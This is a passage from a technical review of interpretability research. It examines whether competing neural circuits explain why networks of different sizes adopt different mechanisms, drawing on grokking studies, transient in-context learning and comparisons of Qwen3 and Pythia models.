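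Similarly, a researcher could estimate the learning coefficient, loss and norm of each mechanism at several widths, then extrapolate to the width at which the mechanisms' free energies are equal for the intended amount of data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives the coefficients for shallow networks directly, which would avoid the extrapolation, but its formulas did not put the coefficients in the order that its explanation of grokking requires.

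In a few cases, researchers can calculate the width from theory without training small networks. For example, Rubin and colleagues' formula predicts that doubling the data quadruples the width above which networks fail to learn the cubic part of the target. Applying the formula to another task would require deriving the critical value again and checking in small networks that training reaches the equilibrium the theory assumes.

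*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) derives a critical width from the training data alone. The network learns several tasks with shared linear features. Each feature's value is the task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature contributes to the task's outputs. A network of width *N* keeps the *N* most valuable features. If the common tasks' features have values of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a rare feature with a value of 0.0004 displaces one of them only at a width of 50. The formula matched the results of training on 32 tasks. Competition for limited width determines which tasks these networks learn, not which of two mechanisms they use for the same task. Applying the formula to a real network would require estimating the features and their values from smaller networks.

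A researcher can also look for the smallest network that can represent a solution. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that add modulo *p* in a network with one hidden layer and quadratic activations. Each hidden unit squares the sum of two waves, one for each input, which produces a wave in the sum of the inputs and several unwanted waves. The waves' starting points are random except for one constraint, which lines up the wanted waves at the right answer. The wanted waves' total over *N* units is proportional to *N*. The unwanted waves largely cancel, and their total grows only as about √*N*, so using four times as many units halves the relative error.

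Trained networks reached high accuracy at smaller widths than this construction, because training produced better starting points than random ones. A construction therefore gives only an upper limit on the minimum size. Song and Ye found that, for several primes including 113, the smallest networks that learned the whole division table had slightly fewer parameters than storing the training answers would take. The rule thus became learnable at a size well below the one at which memorisation becomes faster. Predicting a switch from minimum sizes would require finding the smallest trainable network for each mechanism and showing that training switches to the new mechanism as soon as it becomes available.

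Wurgaft and colleagues' formula models preference. They derive it by comparing the network to an ideal Bayesian learner that learns less from each example as training continues. But the constant that represents the network's bias towards simplicity changes with width. To predict a larger network's strategy, a researcher would have to fit that constant at several small widths and test whether its trend continues. Good predictions for new combinations of training time and number of tasks at one width do not show that the trend would continue.

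### Predictions made before the networks were trained

Song and Ye's clearest test of this kind used the prime 199. They fitted their laws and chose the 19 widths before starting the runs. At every width, at least one of the ten networks generalised without delay, as the laws implied. However, the results for 197 had already made this outcome likely, and Song and Ye describe their comparisons as retrospective.

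The closest example of predicting a change in the final circuit is the wide Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues, who chose its width by extrapolating from narrower transformers. They found a width at which a network could use the Pizza algorithm, but did not predict how often networks of that width would use it.

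## What the evidence shows for language models

Competition between circuits is harder to identify in a language model than in a network that only does arithmetic. No single circuit in a language model predicts all text correctly, so researchers can't rank circuits by how efficiently they solve the whole task.

Varma and colleagues expect circuits in language models to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed, without the gap between two groups of circuits that makes grokking sudden. Suppose a model has memorized some sums, uses shortcuts for others and carries digits for the rest. As models get larger, the balance could shift a few sums at a time, with no abrupt change in accuracy or internal structure. A mechanism found only in a larger model may also be an addition rather than a replacement. Varma and colleagues compare their account with a proposal by Michaud and colleagues, in which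 a model learns many separate algorithms and larger models learn more of them.

### In-context learning that appears and then fades

The best-documented competition between circuits relevant to language models is between in-context learning and in-weights learning, or recalling answers stored in the weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to label a handwritten character that followed a sequence of labelled ones. Each class of character kept the same label throughout training, and every sequence included three labelled examples from the final character's class. The network could therefore either copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights.

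Two kinds of test sequence separated the strategies. One relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random, so the network could find the answer only in the context. The other left the final character's class out of the context, so the network had to use knowledge stored in its weights. In networks with 12 layers and a width of 64, in-context accuracy rose and then faded, while in-weights accuracy slowly increased. This change wasn't visible in the accuracy on training sequences, which reached 100%, or in the training loss, which kept falling. Earlier research with the same settings missed the fading because it stopped after 500,000 steps, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their networks for 50 million.

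Adding layers had no consistent effect on the fading, but in wider networks, in-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more gently. Width might improve in-context learning directly, or it might reduce competition between in-context and in-weights learning for space in the residual stream, the internal signal that every layer reads and adds to. To test these explanations, Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only one of the strategies could solve. Width consistently improved in-weights learning but not in-context learning. That effect alone should have made in-context learning fade sooner in wider networks, but it lasted longer. Reduced competition is therefore the better explanation, although each setting had only two seeds.

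Extra width weakened the competition but did not reverse its outcome, so this is not the effect of capacity described in premise 3. The effect also ran in the opposite direction from the one in the in-context regression and Markov chain experiments, where wider networks relied more on stored tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models may penalise complexity less, in which case they should memorise more. In Singh and colleagues' view, larger models should instead have more room to keep both strategies. Neither group tested its view on language models.

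Penalising large weights (weight decay) stopped the fading within the training times tested, unless the penalty was so strong that in-weights learning failed as well. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains this too, because in-context learning generalises and weight decay therefore favours it when the dataset is large enough. Singh and colleagues also applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. In-context learning still faded when they penalised only the attention layers, but it lasted longer when they penalised only the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located stored facts. This result is better evidence that the two strategies compete than the fading itself, because weakening one helped the other.

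In-context learning also faded when Singh and colleagues replaced the characters with word vectors from LLaMa, a family of language models. They did not test for fading in a language model trained on text. In their experiments, more classes delayed the fading, as did a moderately uneven distribution of classes. Text contains many words, most of them rare, so a language model might stop training long before in-context learning faded.

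### Strategies that help each other

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* examined the same contest in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. In the winning strategy, the network recalled the label it had stored for each character but gave that label only if it appeared somewhere in the context.

This strategy shares half of its circuit with in-context learning. In both, attention heads in the second layer find a label in the context and copy it to the output. The change happens in the first layer. Its heads at first attend to the previous position, which links each label to the character before it, and later to their own position. In a test of this account, networks that combined the second layer from the end of training with first layers from earlier stages went through the same switch.

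Sharing also speeds up learning. A network trained on data that required in-context learning stalled for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had settled on the later strategy. That layer might have kept something from the donor's earlier period of in-context learning, so the researchers repeated the test with a donor whose training data had never allowed in-context learning. Its second layer still helped if they took it after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences, but not earlier or later. The strategy that eventually displaces in-context learning therefore helps in-context learning to form.

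A purely competitive account does not easily explain circuits that share weights. Varma and colleagues' two-circuit model gives each circuit its own parameter norm and adds the penalties. Suppose the in-context circuit needs a squared norm of 10 and the competing circuit needs 12, but 6 of each comes from the same weights. Together they need 16 instead of 22. If the competing circuit already exists, the in-context circuit adds only 4, so the norm a circuit adds depends on what else the network has learned.

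Learning times have the same problem. Song and Ye predicted a crossover partly from the time that networks take to memorise random labels. Timing in-context learning when it is the only option would greatly overestimate how long it takes to appear when both strategies are possible. Predictions from isolated circuits are reliable only if the circuits share little, and researchers would have to check this at each model size.

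The follow-up also includes a larger network with 12 layers, in which in-context learning faded so slowly that it had not disappeared by the end of training. This network had feed-forward layers and used longer sequences, so its size may not be the reason for the slower fading. A small change in the data mattered more. In-context learning persisted in both networks when the relevant example in the context was exactly the same image as the final character.

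### Comparisons between language models of different sizes

No published study appears to show one mechanism replacing another as language models get larger while also matching the models' accuracy and testing whether the mechanisms compete. The closest is *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which compared four Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each prompt had 12 labelled sentences and a new one to label. In some prompts the labels fitted, such as "animal" for sentences about animals and "food" for those about food. In others they were swapped, so sentences about animals were labelled "food" and those about food "animal". Wei and colleagues had earlier found that only large models follow swapped labels.

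Gao and Gao measured the log-odds of the answer that the examples implied. The influence of the examples is the average of the log-odds with normal and swapped labels. The influence of word meaning is half the difference between them. Both influences grew with model size, but that of the examples grew faster:

| Parameters | Influence of word meaning divided by influence of examples | Log-odds of following swapped labels |
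|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.03 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 1.05 |

The last column corresponds to a change from about even odds to nearly 3 to 1. To find the cause, Gao and Gao replaced the output of each attention head in the upper half of each model with its average, one head at a time. In models of every size, they found heads that copy labels from matching examples and heads that suppress certain answers. The combined effect of the heads that suppress word meaning rose from 1.7 units of log-odds in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest.

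The same kinds of parts were therefore present throughout, but their balance shifted, which resembles a drifting mixture more than a mechanism switch. The shift was not silent, because the models' answers changed. Removing heads from finished models shows that some heads work against others when the model answers, but Gao and Gao did not test whether they competed during training. The largest rise in suppression, from 2.1 to 3.6, came between the second and third models, where the number of layers goes from 28 to 36, so depth may matter more than total size.

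Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, reports a sharper change in how models recall facts. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, removing attention from the first layer reduced accuracy by 36%, 97% and 93% respectively. Venkatesh calls the change between the two smaller models a phase transition. These percentages imply starting accuracies of about 54%, 61% and 67%, so the models were not equally accurate in this test. But Venkatesh also used 230 facts that all three models knew, and reports the same pattern across layers.

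That is a useful control, but the conclusion is still doubtful. According to the paper's text, disrupting recall in the smallest model required removing eight heads, but according to its results table, it required removing one. The first layer also feeds every later one, so removing its attention may damage the model's general processing. In the two larger models, the most important head for a different task, working out which of two people received something, was also in the first layer. Measuring the damage on unrelated text would help settle this. Venkatesh did not test whether two recall mechanisms compete.

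Other evidence comes only from models' outputs. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how much a misleading word's logit rises when the word appears in the context. As Pythia models increased from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the rise shrank from 4.85 to 2.06 when the context contradicted known facts, but grew from 1.68 to 2.78 when the context was random. Another model family showed the same opposite trends. The paper proposes two mechanisms that change differently with size, which has the form of premise 3. However, opposite trends in outputs cannot establish that two mechanisms exist or that they compete.

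*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models never learn swapped labels, based partly on an "override rate" of exactly zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, but no answer can match both when the two are opposites. On film reviews, the models gave the swapped label about 52% of the time, roughly what random guessing would produce.

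Conflicts inside a trained model are easier to find. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes Pythia and Llama models in which the middle layers represent the correct answer, but later layers override it with labels from the prompt. This still occurred in a model with 8 billion parameters, which is evidence that the conflict persists as models grow, not that added capacity makes them switch circuits.

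*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for modular arithmetic shared 52% to 82% of their structure across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. Because this comparison is between families, it can't isolate the effect of size. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which similar circuits recurred across models and scales. This makes it less likely that larger models generally use entirely different circuits, though they could still do so for particular tasks.

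### Other reasons for a mechanism to differ with size

Even a clear difference between a small and a large model would have several possible explanations besides competition:

| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The small model cannot implement the mechanism | Look for it earlier in training, or train the small model on data that only this mechanism can solve |
| The models had different data or amounts of training | Use the same data in the same order, and compare many stages of training |
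| The training settings differed | Vary the learning rate and other settings at each size |
| The runs differed by chance | Train several seeds at each size |
| The method of analysis works less well on large models | Test it at each size on models with a known mechanism |

In-context learning can fade during training, so it helps to look at earlier stages, because a network that once used a strategy evidently had the capacity for it. Comparing model families can help too. Gao and Gao found that the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model never developed the heads that copy matching labels, but the smaller Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did. Parameter count alone therefore can't explain their absence from OLMo 2.

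The Pythia models were all trained on the same text in the same order, according to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), but their learning rates differ. Across the six sizes in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), the peak learning rate falls from 0.001 in the three smallest models to 0.0002 in the one with 1.4 billion parameters. In Tian's experiments on modular addition, a higher learning rate alone could make a network memorise instead of generalise. A difference in mechanism between small and large Pythia models could therefore be due to their learning rates rather than their size.

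Two models trained for the same number of steps may be at different stages of learning. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) studied models that learned abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB. It altered a model's internal representation of the rule and counted how often the model's answer changed to fit the other rule. In models trained with small vocabularies, this rarely happened when they first reached 95% accuracy, but it happened much more often after training far beyond convergence. The paper interprets this as a late move from one generalising solution to another that uses symbolic rules. If a larger model goes through such a sequence faster than a smaller one, comparing them at the same training step could make a difference in timing look like a difference in the final mechanism.

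Chance is hard to rule out as the cause of differences between model sizes because developers usually train a large language model only once. Models of different sizes may also not be independent samples. In Gao and Gao's study, the two Qwen3 models with 28 layers had their strongest suppressing head in the same position, and the two with 36 layers shared the positions of their five strongest copying heads. Gao and Gao could not tell whether initialisation, data order or the task was responsible.

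Methods of analysis can also create apparent differences. Bayat Makou and Niu (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Repeated searches on similar inputs found different circuits, and circuits with different connections often performed the same computation. By contrast, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that variants of one task can rely on different mechanisms within a single model. In 86 of 136 pairs of variants, one variant's circuit explained the other variant, but not the reverse. Comparisons across model sizes therefore need to use identical prompts and examine what the circuits do as well as their connections.

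Removing one head at a time also becomes less informative if larger models spread a computation over more heads. In the Qwen3 models, the strongest copying head accounted for 22% of the log-odds at the smallest size and 15% at the largest, so a fixed threshold for calling a head important would miss more of the mechanism in the larger model. Removing groups of heads reduces this problem. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, Gao and Gao found that removing any single head in the upper layers changed the log-odds by at most 0.12, but removing 24 suppressing heads together raised them by 1.9.

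If sizes still differed after all these controls, testing for competition would require an intervention during training. Researchers could penalise the weights that one mechanism relies on, as Singh and colleagues did with the feed-forward layers, and repeat this at several sizes. If the mechanisms compete, the other should then last longer or take over at a different size. Some strategies also help each other, so suppressing one too early could prevent the other from forming.
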